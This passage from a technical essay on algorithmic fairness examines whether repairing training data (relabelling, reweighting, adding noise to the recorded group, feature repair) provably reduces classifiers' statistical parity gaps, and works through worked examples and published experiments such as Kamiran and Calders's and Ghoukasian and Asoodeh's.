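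The attribute-blind score is a mixture of the two groups' scores,

η(x) = P(A=1 | X=x) · η(x, 1) + P(A=0 | X=x) · η(x, 0).

Everyone with the same features gets the same mixture. The exam mark is a partial proxy for sex, since only women have low marks and only men have high marks. But it does not reveal anyone's sex in the middle range, where the repaired labels depend on sex. A feature that revealed everyone's sex would let the classifier recover the correct scores, so a partial proxy can do more harm here than a perfect one.

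Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, limit how wrong such scores can be for a group. A score is calibrated for a group if, for example, 70% of the members with a score of 70% have positive labels. The calibration gap is the average distance from this ideal. For scores trained to minimise squared error, they prove that

calibration gap in a group ≤ 2 · √(excess loss / the group's share of the population).

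The excess loss is how much larger the squared error is than that of the best score that uses both the features and the group. It has three parts:

- the error from having a limited sample,
- the error from using a model that is too simple,
- the error from not knowing the group.

In the exam example, the third part is 1/8, so the bound allows a calibration gap of 100 points, though the actual gap is 25 points in each group. The guarantee is weak even when the excess loss is small. An excess loss of 0.01 allows a calibration gap of 28 points in a group that makes up half the population, and 63 points in one that makes up a tenth.

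Removing the group variable can have less effect on real data. On the Adult income data, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt found that it made scores only slightly less calibrated. But they used the original labels, and the missing variable can matter more after a repair that gives different labels to men and women with the same features. Calibration also doesn't determine what share of each group scores above a threshold. In the 51% example, the scores are perfectly calibrated, yet the shares differ by 96 points.

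### Causes that lie in training

A learning algorithm usually estimates scores less accurately for a small group. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm leaves a calibration gap of the order of 1/√(pn), where n is the number of training records and p is the smallest group's share. If that group makes up 5% of 10,000 records, its scores are therefore roughly as precise as scores learned from a dataset of 500 records.

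The larger group also has more influence on the model. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all records, and it can lower that average by fitting the majority well even if the model then fits the minority worse. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) describes this for software that grades schoolwork by pupils, some of whom are still learning English. The work of pupils who already speak English well mostly determines the boundary for a high score. Amplification occurs when these pupils get more of the undeserved high scores and English learners get more of the undeserved low ones.

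Training can also cause errors when the data has no minority. Leino and colleagues found that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step, gives too much weight to features that only weakly predict the label when training data is scarce. If more of these weak features point towards one label, the model predicts that label too often, even when half of the true labels are positive. If the weak features are also more common in one group, the model can make this error at different rates across groups.

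Regularisation, which penalises complicated models to stop them from memorising the data, can increase or reduce disparities. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt found that stronger regularisation on the Adult data made the scores leave out more of what a person's group reveals about the label. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) uses a simplified model of neural networks to compare one model trained on two equally large groups with separate models for each group. With strong regularisation, the difference in prediction error between the groups was about the same in both cases. With weaker regularisation, sharing a model generally increased the difference if the shared model had more parameters than training records and reduced it if it had fewer. The study measured error, not acceptance rates, but its results give little support to any general rule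 about regularisation.

Fairness penalties can favour the majority too. Lei, Gohari and Farnia (2024), in *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms*, assume that the features and group determine the label. They prove that if one group makes up more than half of the population, the most accurate classifier that satisfies statistical parity accepts every group at the majority's label rate. Suppose 80% of people belong to a group with a label rate of 30%, and the rest have a label rate of 10%. Accepting 30% of each group misclassifies at least 20% of the minority, or 4% of the population, while accepting 10% of each group misclassifies at least 20% of the majority, or 16% of the population.

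The theorem also covers approximate parity. If the majority's share is 1/2 + δ and the permitted violation of parity is ε, then for every group

|acceptance rate − majority's label rate| ≤ (1/2 + 1/(4δ)) · ε.

Here ε is an upper bound on the total distance between the group rates and the overall rates, summed over all groups and both possible predictions. With a majority of 80%, the multiplier is 1.33.

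Lei and colleagues found the same pattern in American re-offending records, using a sample they had made 80% non-white. An ordinary neural network gave negative predictions to 46.0% of the majority and 74.7% of the minority. Adding a fairness penalty changed these figures to 46.3% and 49.0%, so nearly all the change was in the minority's rate. They then trained the model to perform well under different mixtures of the groups, which brought the rates to 61.6% and 62.5% and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

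If a repair has fully balanced the labels, the theorem predicts no shift towards the majority, because both groups already have the same rate. The majority's influence matters when the repair is incomplete or when someone uses a fairness penalty instead of a repair.

### What more data can remove

In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) divide group differences in error rates into differences in variance, bias and noise. Variance comes from the particular training sample, bias comes from a model that cannot fit the groups equally well, and noise is outcome variation that the features don't explain. More records reduce the variance, a more flexible model can reduce the bias, and only new features reduce the noise. They prove that if the noise differs between groups, equalising the expected error rates requires new information or added bias or variance.

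A similar division applies to the causes of unequal acceptance rates:

| Cause | Effect of more records of the same kind | What else can help |
|---|---|---|
| Different spreads of exact scores | None | More informative features, or a different decision rule |
| No access to the group | None | The attribute itself, or features that reveal it |
| A model that is too simple | Little | A more flexible model |
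| Imprecise scores for a small group | Reduces it | Collecting more records from that group |
| Too much weight on weak features | Reduces it | Removing some of those features |
| A fairness penalty that follows the majority | None | Giving the groups more equal weight |

More training data can make a gap more likely. In the 51% example, suppose an algorithm estimates group one's score by counting positive labels, and accepts the whole group if they are a majority. With 100 records from that group, it accepts the group in about 54% of training runs. With 10,000 records, it does so in about 98% of them. Chance can hide the gap in a small sample, but this becomes less likely as the sample grows and the algorithm settles on the most accurate rule, which has the full 96-point gap.

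### Replacing the threshold with a lottery

One reply is that the threshold is at fault, not the data. The lottery from the previous section, which uses each person's score as their chance of acceptance, accepts 51% of both groups in the extreme case. The error rate rises by less than one point in each group, because nearly everyone's score in that case is close to 50%. The increase is larger for scores further from 50%, up to a peak at 25% and 75%, where the lottery raises the chance of an error from 25% to 37.5%.

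Using less randomness is a compromise. The full lottery is the same as adding a random number between −50 and 50 points to each score and applying a threshold of 50%. Limiting the random number to between −5 and 5 points affects only decisions about people with scores between 45% and 55%. In the extreme case, this reduces the gap from 96 points to 18. Lu and Smits prove that adding more noise never reduces the total loss from wrong selections, with each mistake weighted by the person's distance from the threshold. Randomising only near the threshold therefore avoids the most serious mistakes.

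An attribute-blind lottery can still leave a gap, and in the exam example the full 50-point gap remains. Chen and colleagues also argue that randomising predictions is ethically unjustifiable in clinical tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is.

If a developer publishes calibrated scores instead of decisions, a hospital with limited beds or a bank with limited funds still has to choose whom to accept. The gap returns if it makes that choice by applying a threshold to the scores.

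## When does lowering the label gap provably lower the classifier's gap?

Balanced labels do not guarantee equal acceptance rates, but repairing data would still be worthwhile if reducing the label gap always reduced the gap in predictions. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh published a theorem of this kind in November 2025. Under the theorem, if one of two datasets has a smaller label gap, its classifier has a statistical parity gap no larger than that of the other dataset's classifier.

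The theorem assumes that:

- the sensitive attribute has two values,
- each group makes up the same share of both datasets,
- each classifier accepts as many people as have positive labels,
- each classifier is DA-optimal among the classifiers that meet the previous condition,
- the two classifiers are equally accurate.

One classifier dominates another if it is at least as accurate, its gap is no larger, and it is strictly better on at least one of the two. A classifier is DA-optimal (discrimination-accuracy optimal, a term from Kamiran and Calders) within a class if no other classifier in that class dominates it.

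### Mistakes that narrow the gap

The proof relies on a formula for DA-optimal classifiers. The favoured group is the one with the higher label rate. A classifier narrows the gap when it rejects a member of the favoured group who has a positive label or accepts a member of the other group who has a negative label, and the opposite mistakes widen it.

A DA-optimal classifier makes no widening mistakes. Suppose a classifier wrongly accepts someone in the favoured group. It accepts as many people as have positive labels, so it must also wrongly reject someone. Correcting both mistakes keeps the number of acceptances the same and raises accuracy. If the rejected person is also in the favoured group, the gap stays the same; otherwise it narrows. The corrected classifier therefore dominates the original. The same argument rules out wrongly rejecting someone in the other group.

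That leaves only narrowing mistakes, with equal numbers of false negatives in the favoured group and false positives in the other. If there are m of each among n people, the error rate is 2m/n. With group sizes n₁ and n₀, the gap narrows by m/n₁ + m/n₀, which equals mn/(n₁n₀). Eliminating m gives the formula that Kamiran and Calders proved:

error rate = 2 · P(A=0) · P(A=1) · (label gap − statistical parity gap).

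With the original labels for the ten job applicants, a classifier that rejects one hired man and accepts one rejected woman makes two mistakes in ten, and the gap falls from 40 points to zero. The formula gives the same error rate, 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 40% = 20%.

These classifiers lie on a straight line that starts at the perfect classifier on a graph of accuracy against the gap. They also have the smallest gap possible for their error rates under Zhao and Gordon's inequality. If the classifier may accept any number of people, the line has a different slope, because making every error in the smaller group narrows the gap with the fewest errors. The error rate is then the smaller group's share times the reduction in the gap.

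### From the formula to the theorem

Rearranging the formula gives

statistical parity gap = label gap − error rate / (2 · P(A=0) · P(A=1)).

If two datasets have the same group shares and their classifiers have the same error rate, the last term is the same for both. Lowering the label gap by 8 points then lowers the classifier's gap by 8 points.

Both equalities are necessary. In each row below, every classifier is on its line, but the dataset with the smaller label gap has the less fair classifier.

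| What differs | Larger label gap | Smaller label gap |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (equal groups) | Label gap 20 points, error rate 8%, classifier's gap 4 points | Label gap 10 points, error rate 1%, classifier's gap 8 points |
| Group shares (error rate 3%) | Label gap 20 points, groups of 10% and 90%, classifier's gap 3.3 points | Label gap 15 points, equal groups, classifier's gap 9 points |

The theorem would fail if gaps could be negative. Kamiran and Calders count a gap in favour of the other group as negative, so a classifier that reverses the discrimination can be DA-optimal under their definition. With groups of equal size and an error rate of 15%, label gaps of 30 and 10 points then give classifier gaps of 0 and −20 points, so the classifier trained on the fairer dataset has the larger absolute gap. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh measure gaps without a sign, which excludes such reversals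 in a large population.

The theorem also needs an assumption that its statement leaves out. Kamiran and Calders's proof assumes that a classifier exists for every way of accepting and rejecting the people in the data, including the perfect one. Real classifiers see only people's features and perhaps their group, so they must treat people alike when these are the same. If such people have different labels, no perfect classifier exists and the formula can fail.

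The earlier example of 200 people shows this. Its label gap was zero, and the most accurate rule accepted everyone with a degree. That rule was 80% accurate and had a gap of 40 points. A second dataset also has two groups of 100, and half of each group has a degree. In the favoured group, 45 of the 50 people with a degree and 15 of the 50 without one have positive labels. In the other group, the numbers are 35 and 5. The label gap is therefore 20 points. Accepting everyone with a degree is again the most accurate rule and is again 80% accurate, but its gap is now zero.

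These two datasets meet all five conditions. The groups are equal in size, and each rule accepts 100 people, the number with positive labels. Both rules are DA-optimal among rules that use the degree and the group, because no other such rule is as accurate. Yet the classifier for the dataset with balanced labels has the larger gap. The theorem is therefore correct only where features and group determine the label and the classifier can single out individuals.

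### How accurate the classifier has to be

Even if a perfect classifier exists, the formula applies only to very accurate classifiers. An absolute gap can't be negative, so the error rate of a DA-optimal classifier is at most 2 · P(A=0) · P(A=1) times the label gap. That is half the label gap when the groups are the same size and less when they aren't.

This lets us check whether the classifiers in Ghoukasian and Asoodeh's experiments could be DA-optimal. After their repair, they report an accuracy of 86.1% on the Adult income data and 68.1% on COMPAS, a set of criminal records from Broward County, Florida, labelled by whether each person re-offended.

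The Adult label gap below comes from Kamiran and Calders. The COMPAS label gap comes from counts in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* (2017), where 1,661 of 3,175 Black defendants and 822 of 2,103 white defendants re-offended.

| | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Actual label gap | 19.5 points | 13.2 points |
| Lowest accuracy a DA-optimal classifier can have | 91.4% | 93.7% |
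| Reported accuracy | 86.1% | 68.1% |
| Smallest label gap consistent with that accuracy, for any group sizes | 27.8 points | 63.8 points |
| The same for the actual group sizes | 31.4 points | 66.5 points |
| Reported statistical parity gap | 11.0 points | 24.3 points |
| Label gap the formula requires for that accuracy and parity gap | 42.4 points | 90.8 points |

Neither classifier comes close to the error rate that the theorem allows. The Adult figures use the standard label, an income above $50,000, while Ghoukasian and Asoodeh write that their label is an income above $26,000. The lower threshold changes the label gap, but the gap would have to more than double to fit the formula. The repair makes the mismatch worse, because shrinking the label gap lowers the error rate that the theorem allows.

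On COMPAS, the mistakes widen the reported gap to nearly twice the label gap, but a DA-optimal classifier's gap can't exceed the label gap. This happens with more than one method. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) trained an ordinary logistic regression on the same kind of records and found a parity gap of 27.2 points. That model also accepted 60.5% of people, although about 53% had the favourable label. On Adult, the same type of model accepted 12.8%, although about 24% had high incomes. So the condition on the number of acceptances fails as well.

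Ordinary training gives no reason to expect anything else, because it is designed to reduce errors, whatever their effect on the gap. Kamiran and Calders's decision tree for Adult had an error rate of nearly 14% but a gap only 3 points below the label gap. A DA-optimal classifier would achieve that reduction with an error rate of 1.3%.

When the label gap is zero, the permitted error rate is also zero, so the theorem covers only a perfect classifier. The equal-accuracy condition then requires the classifier on the unrepaired data to be perfect too. A perfect classifier reproduces the labels, so it follows without the theorem that each classifier's gap equals its label gap. The guarantee is therefore least informative for a complete repair, the case that matters most to people who repair data.

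### Starting from an imperfect classifier

Kamiran and Calders have a second result for classifiers that already make mistakes. It takes an existing classifier and flips some of its predictions at random, with probabilities that depend on the person's group and the original prediction. For the best such changes that keep the number of acceptances the same, the expected loss of accuracy is

(2 · accuracy − 1) · 2 · P(A=0) · P(A=1) · (old parity gap − new parity gap).

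Removing the decision tree's whole 16.5-point gap on Adult would lower accuracy by about 5 points. Using the scores to choose which predictions to change loses less accuracy, at least for small reductions in the gap, because the classifier is least sure about people near the threshold.

This result is more realistic, but it starts from the classifier's own gap and does not involve the label gap, so it cannot show that repairing the data helps. It also requires the classifier to use the sensitive attribute when making decisions. Kamiran and Calders consider that undesirable and treat these classifiers as theoretical limits to approach, not as methods to use.

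### Adding noise to the recorded attribute

Ghoukasian and Asoodeh use their theorem to justify a repair that changes only the record of each person's group. The noise comes from local differential privacy, in which people randomise their own answers before handing them over, so that they need not trust whoever collects the data. A randomising procedure M satisfies ε-local differential privacy if, for any two true values a and a′ and any report z,

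P(M(a) = z) ≤ e^ε · P(M(a′) = z).

At ε = 0, a report reveals nothing about the person's group. At ε = 1, any report is at most 2.72 times as likely from one group as from the other. Randomized response meets the limit for a given ε by recording the true group with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 73% at ε = 1. The earlier example, in which a quarter of the entries flipped, has an ε of about 1.1.

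By their Lemma 1, randomized response, including its version for more than two groups, never increases the label gap. After the noise is added, each recorded group is a mixture of people from all the true groups, so its label rate is a weighted average of the true groups' rates and lies between the lowest and highest of them.

For two groups, they then look for the noise that shrinks the label gap most at a given ε. Let p and q be the probabilities of recording members of groups 0 and 1 correctly, and let Z be the recorded group. The fraction of the label gap that remains is

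P(A=0) · P(A=1) · (p + q − 1) / [P(Z=0) · P(Z=1)].

Recording everyone's group by coin flip makes this zero. The data is then perfectly "fair", but the column contains no information, so the repair amounts to deleting it. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh exclude this solution by requiring the procedure to reveal exactly as much as ε allows. The best remaining choice records members of the larger group by coin flip and members of the smaller group correctly with probability 1 − e^(−ε)/2.

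With ε = 1 and a population that is two-thirds men, as Adult roughly is, the two procedures compare as follows:

| | Randomized response | Optimal mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Women recorded correctly | 73% | 82% |
| Men recorded correctly | 73% | 50% |
| Wrong entries overall | 27% | 39% |
| Share of people recorded as men | 57.7% | 39.5% |
| Share of the label gap that remains | 42% | 29% |
| Label gap on Adult, originally 19.5 points | 8.2 points | 5.7 points |

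Ghoukasian and Asoodeh's theorem assumes two groups. For more than two, there is no such simple answer, so they search numerically for the best probabilities, with a limit on the share of wrong entries.

### Why the theorem does not cover this repair

The optimal mechanism changes the group shares at every ε above zero, which violates the theorem's requirement that each group's share be the same in both datasets. In the example, men are 66.7% of the population but only 39.5% of the records. Preserving the shares would require misrecording as many women as men, but the mechanism misrecords half of the larger group and less than half of the smaller one.

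This failure is the easier one to repair. Putting each dataset's own shares into the formula gives slightly different slopes, but the conclusion still holds in the example because the label gap shrinks so much.

A more serious problem is that the theorem, applied to the noisy data, concerns the gap in acceptance rates between people recorded as men and people recorded as women, and many of those records are now wrong. Suppose a classifier ignores the group column and accepts men 16.7 points more often than women. The noise doesn't change its decisions, but its gap measured on the noisy records from the example is only 4.9 points.

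Adding noise to the attribute can reduce the label gap to zero without changing an attribute-blind classifier. Such a classifier learns only from X and Y, which the noise leaves unchanged, so training it before or after the noise is added gives the same result. Relabelling and reweighting can change the classifier because they alter the relation it learns between features and labels.

### When the noise helps and when it does harm

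*A Systematic and Formal Study of the Impact of Local Differential Privacy on Fairness* (Makhlouf, Stefanović and colleagues, 2024) derives conditions for randomized response without requiring DA-optimality. It assumes that the classifier predicts the more common label for each combination of features and recorded group, and that the classifier receives people's true groups when it makes decisions.

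For people with features x, let d(x, a) be the share of the population that has those features, belongs to group a and has a positive label, minus the corresponding share with a negative label. The classifier accepts them if d is zero or more. If the noise keeps a record correct with probability p, training on noisy data replaces d(x, a) with

p · d(x, a) + (1 − p) · d(x, a′),

where a′ is the other group. Each group's value moves towards the other's. With enough noise, two people with the same features get the same decision, and the noise never reverses which of them has the advantage.

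For the overall gap, Makhlouf and colleagues also assume "uniform discrimination", meaning that the labels don't favour one group at some feature values and the other group at others. If the features are also unrelated to the group, the overall gap lies between its original value and zero. If the features carry information about the group, as they usually do, the noise can still only shift the gap in favour of the group that the labels put at a disadvantage, but it can shift the gap past zero.

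One of their simulated datasets shows how. The numbers are people out of every 100.

| Feature value | Group 1: positive labels | Group 1: negative labels | Group 0: positive labels | Group 0: negative labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 24 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 17 | 3 | 17 | 27 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The label rates are 46% and 40%, a gap of 6 points. Without noise, the classifier accepts members of group 1 whose feature value is 1 or 2, but accepts members of group 0 only if their value is 2. It accepts 46% of group 1 and 6% of group 0, a gap of 40 points.

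Among people with feature value 1, negative labels outnumber positive ones by 10 in group 0, and positive labels outnumber negative ones by 14 in group 1. Once the noise flips more than about 42% of the records, the surplus of 14 positives outweighs the surplus of 10 negatives, and the classifier starts accepting people with value 1 in both groups. It now accepts 94% of group 0, because most of that group has this value, and still accepts 46% of group 1, so the gap is 48 points in the other direction. In Makhlouf and colleagues' simulations with trained classifiers, the gap also reversed, from 39 points in one direction to 46 in the other.

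Meanwhile, the label gap in the noisy records has dropped from 6 points to at most one. The two groups are the same size, so the noise preserves their shares, as the theorem requires. The DA-optimality condition fails because the original classifier is wrong about 23% of people and the formula permits an error rate of at most 3%. Checking the new classifier against the recorded groups would show a gap of at most 8 points, not 48.

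In another of their simulated datasets, people with the same features already get the same decision, and the classifier's gap of 26 points comes entirely from the features. Strong noise reduces the label gap from 6 points to almost nothing, but the classifier's gap stays at 26.

For equal opportunity, Makhlouf and colleagues also prove that the noise never worsens the gap in true positive rates if people with the same features have the same chance of a positive label in both groups. But under that condition their classifier does not use group membership even without the noise, so adding the noise changes none of its decisions and leaves the gap unchanged.

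On real data, the noise mostly reduced the gap between groups. With a random forest, a standard method, the gap between Black defendants and others in COMPAS fell from 21 points to 15, averaged over 100 runs. In LSAC, a dataset of American law students in which the label is passing the bar exam, the gap between Black students and others fell from 13 points to 9. On Adult, the overall gap between men and women fell only slightly.

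The results for German credit records were unstable. Makhlouf and colleagues attribute this to a violation of uniform discrimination, since women had better labels than men among applicants with a poor credit history but worse labels among those with a good one. This check used only one of the many features in the data, so the explanation is plausible but not certain.

### What the experiments can show

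Ghoukasian and Asoodeh tested their mechanism on Adult and LSAC with gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees. They trained on 80% of the records, with noise added to the sensitive attribute, and tested on the rest with the true attribute. They repeated this with 20 random seeds. With sex as the sensitive attribute, the optimal mechanism nearly halved both the statistical parity gap and the equal opportunity gap on LSAC. On Adult, it improved fairness by at least 2 points. Accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained without noise.

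They also tried sensitive attributes with five or ten values, such as race, family income, and race combined with sex. The new mechanism was about as fair as existing ones at low ε and fairer at high ε.

The advantage at high ε arises because the optimal mechanism for two groups scrambles far more of the column than randomized response does, under the same formal privacy guarantee. A classifier trained on a scrambled column will tend to rely on it less. As ε grows, randomized response leaves nearly all records intact, while the optimal mechanism still records the larger group by coin flip and so gets half of it wrong. At ε = 4, randomized response gets 1.8% of the entries wrong.

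A second set of tests compared the mechanism at ε = 1 with FairProjection, a method from *Beyond Adult and COMPAS* (2022) that adjusts a trained classifier's outputs to meet a chosen fairness target. The mean equalized odds gap is the average of the differences in true and false positive rates. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over 30 trials.

| Dataset and method | Accuracy | Statistical parity gap (points) | Mean equalized odds gap (points) |
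|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, FairProjection | 86.1% | 11.5 ± 0.3 | 6.7 ± 0.8 |
| Adult, noise | 86.1% | 11.0 ± 0.3 | 5.8 ± 0.6 |
| COMPAS, FairProjection | 68.1% | 26.8 ± 0.8 | 22.3 ± 0.8 |
| COMPAS, noise | 68.1% | 24.3 ± 1.1 | 20.2 ± 0.9 |

The noise did slightly better on both datasets, but this is weak evidence of which method can make a classifier fairer, because the comparison tested FairProjection only at the accuracy that the noise gave. FairProjection lets its user accept lower accuracy in return for a smaller gap. On records of American high-school pupils, *Beyond Adult and COMPAS* reports that FairProjection cut the mean equalized odds gap from 17 points to 4 while lowering accuracy by less than one point.

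The last comparison was with FairBalance, which reweights the training records so that positive and negative labels are equally common within each group. All models were logistic regressions.

| Dataset and method | Accuracy | Equal opportunity gap (points) | Mean equalized odds gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing, FairBalance | 84.5% | 8.6 ± 1.4 | 2.3 ± 0.7 |
| Bank marketing, noise | 90.1% | 3.7 ± 0.9 | 2.7 ± 0.6 |
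| Maths grades, FairBalance | 91.7% | 5.8 ± 1.7 | 5.2 ± 1.3 |
| Maths grades, noise | 91.6% | 5.1 ± 1.5 | 5.1 ± 1.2 |
| German credit, FairBalance | 70.4% | 19.7 ± 3.6 | 17.2 ± 3.1 |
| German credit, noise | 76.3% | 19.7 ± 3.1 | 20.6 ± 2.8 |

The noise was more accurate on two of the three datasets, and its only clear gain in fairness was in equal opportunity on the bank data. FairBalance's weights bring the label gap to zero, whereas the noise at ε = 1 only reduces it. If the label gap determined fairness, FairBalance should have had an advantage. However, the theorem covers only statistical parity, which this comparison does not include.

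The experiments lack a baseline in which the same model is trained without the sensitive attribute, so we can't tell what the noise contributes. The noise works by making that column less informative, so deleting the column is the natural limit of the method. Deletion alone cut the gap of Kamiran and Calders's decision tree from 34.9 points to 17.9 on Dutch census data, but made no real difference on American census data.

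## Does the repair still hold when the classifier meets unrepaired data?

A bound that compares a classifier's gap with the label gap in repaired data applies to a hypothetical population in which everyone's record has been repaired the same way. In deployment, the classifier is usually used on the original, unrepaired population. Kamiran and Calders therefore repaired only the training data in their experiments and always tested on unmodified records.

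Some repairs survive the change of population better than others. A group's acceptance rate is

P(Ŷ=1 | A=a) = Σₓ P(X=x | A=a) · h(x, a),

where h(x, a) is 1 if the classifier accepts people with those features and 0 if it rejects them. The formula contains no labels. After training, the statistical parity gap depends only on the mix of features within each group, so a guarantee carries over to the original population if the repair left that mix alone.

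### Relabelling

Relabelling meets this condition because it changes neither X nor A. Zhang and colleagues state the consequence as Corollary 1 of their bound for new people. Suppose someone changes only the labels, trains a classifier on them, and finds that

|label gap + error bias| ≤ τ,

with both terms measured on the new labels. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ(t), the classifier's gap in the original population is at most τ + t. Here δ(t) is the same chance of failure as in their Theorem 1.

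They turn the corollary into a two-phase procedure. The first phase relabels the data until the label gap is at most τ, then trains a classifier. If the label gap and the error bias still add up to more than τ, the second phase adjusts the classifier with RandomFlip, which reverses some predictions at random, with a different probability for each group. If 40% of a group have positive labels but the classifier accepts 50%, rejecting a random fifth of the accepted people brings the rate down to 40%. False positives and false negatives in that group are then equal in number.

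To test this on a population whose true gap they knew, Zhang and colleagues fitted a causal model to the Adult income data, with every attribute reduced to two values, and drew artificial training sets from the model. In this population, the gap between men and women in the rate of high incomes is 13 points. They set τ to 5 points, trained decision trees, and repeated the experiment 100 times at each sample size. The table shows the trees' average gaps in the original population, in points.

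| Training records | No repair | Relabelling only | Relabelling and RandomFlip | Feature repair and RandomFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13.9 | 6.8 | 1.5 | 9.2 |
| 2,000 | 13.0 | 6.7 | 1.6 | 9.5 |
| 10,000 | 13.8 | 6.1 | 1.3 | 10.7 |

Relabelling brought the label gap below half a point, but the gap in the trees' predictions fell by only about half and missed the 5-point target at every sample size. The rest of the reduction came from RandomFlip, which changes some of those predictions. But RandomFlip requires each new applicant's group, and anyone allowed to use that information could give both groups the same acceptance rate without relabelling anything. Relabelling only reduces the number of predictions that have to change.

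Zhang and colleagues' corollary gives a sufficient but not a necessary condition for a guarantee, so their conclusion that a repair should modify only the labels to have one is too strong. A feature repair can also hold on new data if new people's features are repaired in the same way. For any repair, measuring the gap on held-out records still works, as long as those records are unrepaired.

### Reweighting

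Reweighting leaves every record as it was, so it may seem as safe as relabelling. It isn't, because the weights change how much each kind of person counts. The weight for someone in group a with label y is

w(a, y) = P(A=a) · P(Y=y) / P(A=a, Y=y).

These weights make the label rate in every group equal to the overall rate. Everyone with the same group and label gets the same weight, so the weights don't change the mix of features among, for example, hired women. A fixed classifier therefore has the same true and false positive rates in each group with or without the weights.

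The mix of features among women as a whole does change, because hired women now count for more. Let pₐ be the label rate in group a and p the overall rate. The group's acceptance rates are

- on the original data: FPRₐ + (TPRₐ − FPRₐ) · pₐ,
- on the weighted data: FPRₐ + (TPRₐ − FPRₐ) · p,

where TPRₐ and FPRₐ are the group's true and false positive rates.

Suppose two groups are the same size, and 60% of the first and 40% of the second have positive labels. In both groups, a classifier accepts 80% of people with positive labels and 20% of people with negative labels. In the weighted data, half of each group has positive labels, so the classifier accepts 50% of each group and achieves parity. On the original data, it accepts 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of the first group and 44% of the second, a gap of 12 points.

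For any classifier, if group 1 is the one with the higher label rate and gaps can be negative,

original gap = weighted gap + (TPR₁ − FPR₁)(p₁ − p) + (TPR₀ − FPR₀)(p − p₀).

If the classifier does better than chance in each group, the added terms are positive, so going back to the original data moves the gap in favour of group 1. The shift grows as the classifier predicts better, and for a perfect classifier it equals the whole label gap. Such a classifier therefore has to favour group 0 on the weighted data to reach parity among real applicants.

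The example of the ten job applicants shows that weighting the data may not make a classifier any fairer. Suppose a classifier sees only the job type. Among the healthcare applicants, the hired man and the hired woman have a total weight of 2.25, against 2 for the rejected man, so the classifier accepts healthcare applicants. It also accepts everyone who applied for a board job and rejects everyone who applied in education. On the weighted records, it accepts all the men and 60% of the women, a gap of 40 points. Among the actual applicants, it accepts all five men and two of the five women, a gap of 60 points. Training without weights gives the same classifier, so in this case the weights changed only the measured gap.

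The same algebra applies on average to resampling if every record with a given group and label is equally likely to be duplicated or dropped. Kamiran and Calders also propose preferential sampling, which duplicates or drops the records closest to the decision boundary first. This changes the mix of features among records with the same group and label, so a classifier's error rates can differ between the resampled and original data.

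Reweighting can still help because it changes the scores a classifier learns, but a label gap of zero on the weighted data does not determine how much.

### Feature repair

Suppose exam marks follow a bell curve in each group, with an average of 65 for men and 55 for women, and a standard deviation of 10 for both. A repair subtracts 5 from every man's mark and adds 5 to every woman's. A classifier trained on the repaired marks accepts anyone above 60, which is half of each group. If new applicants arrive with unrepaired marks, it accepts 69% of the men and 31% of the women.

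Zhang and colleagues' feature repair had the same weakness. They repaired the training features but drew new people from the original population, and the gap stayed at 9 to 11 points even after RandomFlip had balanced the errors on the repaired records. They report almost no label gap after the feature repair, which is puzzling because changing features alone cannot change a label gap. Either their version also changed something else or they measured the gap differently.

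Calmon and colleagues built their method to transform new people as well. In training, the random changes to a person's features depend on the original features, the label and the group. A new applicant has no label yet, so they average over the two possible labels:

P(x̂ | x, a) = Σ_y P(Y=y | X=x, A=a) · P(x̂ | x, y, a),

where x̂ stands for the repaired features. If applicants come from the same population as the training data, their repaired features then have the same distribution within each group as the repaired training features, and a parity gap measured there carries over. This still does not guarantee that the gap is small. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of standardised descriptions of fairness methods, notes that the guarantee for this method covers the dataset and not the model's outcome.

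An organisation that adopts such a repair has to apply the transformation to every applicant for as long as it uses the classifier. It also needs an estimate of each applicant's chance of a positive label. Because the changes are random, two identical applicants can end up with different features and different decisions.

Calmon and colleagues' limit on how much any single record can change also matters here. They point out that without it, a repair could replace each person's record with one drawn at random from the whole population. This would remove discrimination and preserve the overall statistics perfectly, but the new record would contain no information about that person.

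### Knowing the group at decision time

The hardest requirement to meet is often legal. In the exam example, a mark of 62 becomes 57 for a man and 67 for a woman, so the woman gets in and the man does not. Repairing the marks and applying a single threshold of 60 has the same effect as requiring 65 from men and 55 from women.

In American law, explicitly using a protected attribute in decisions is called disparate treatment. Calmon and colleagues acknowledge that models using the attribute may count as this, but argue that the purpose is to reduce disparate impact, meaning unequal outcomes from rules that do not mention the attribute. Kamiran and Calders avoid the problem by designing methods that use the attribute only in training. One legal example they give is a March 2011 European Court of Justice ruling that, from December 2012, insurers could no longer charge women less than men, despite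 historical evidence that male drivers had more accidents.

The objection does not apply everywhere. Wang, Ustun and Calmon (2019), in *Repairing without Retraining*, note that doctors may use sensitive attributes in predictions, and that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act permits lenders to use age in credit scoring. Their method is for organisations that have bought a classifier and cannot retrain it, such as a hospital whose readmission model treats men and women equally well in the training data but not among its own patients. The method changes features only for the group that the classifier serves worse. Since this improves the group's outcomes on average, its members have a reason to disclose their membership.

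Copying the other group's features gives an attribute-blind classifier statistical parity, but it can make other gaps worse. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, it raises the gap in false positive rates from 25 to 44 points, while a different change to the features removes that gap.

Researchers test repairs on different kinds of data, which affects how their results should be read. *CausalPre* (2025) trains classifiers on repaired data and tests them on unrepaired data. It notes that the original protocol for a rival method, OTClean, modified both the training and the test data. Results from OTClean's protocol are relevant only to an organisation that will also repair its applicants' data.

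### Synthetic data that is fair only to itself

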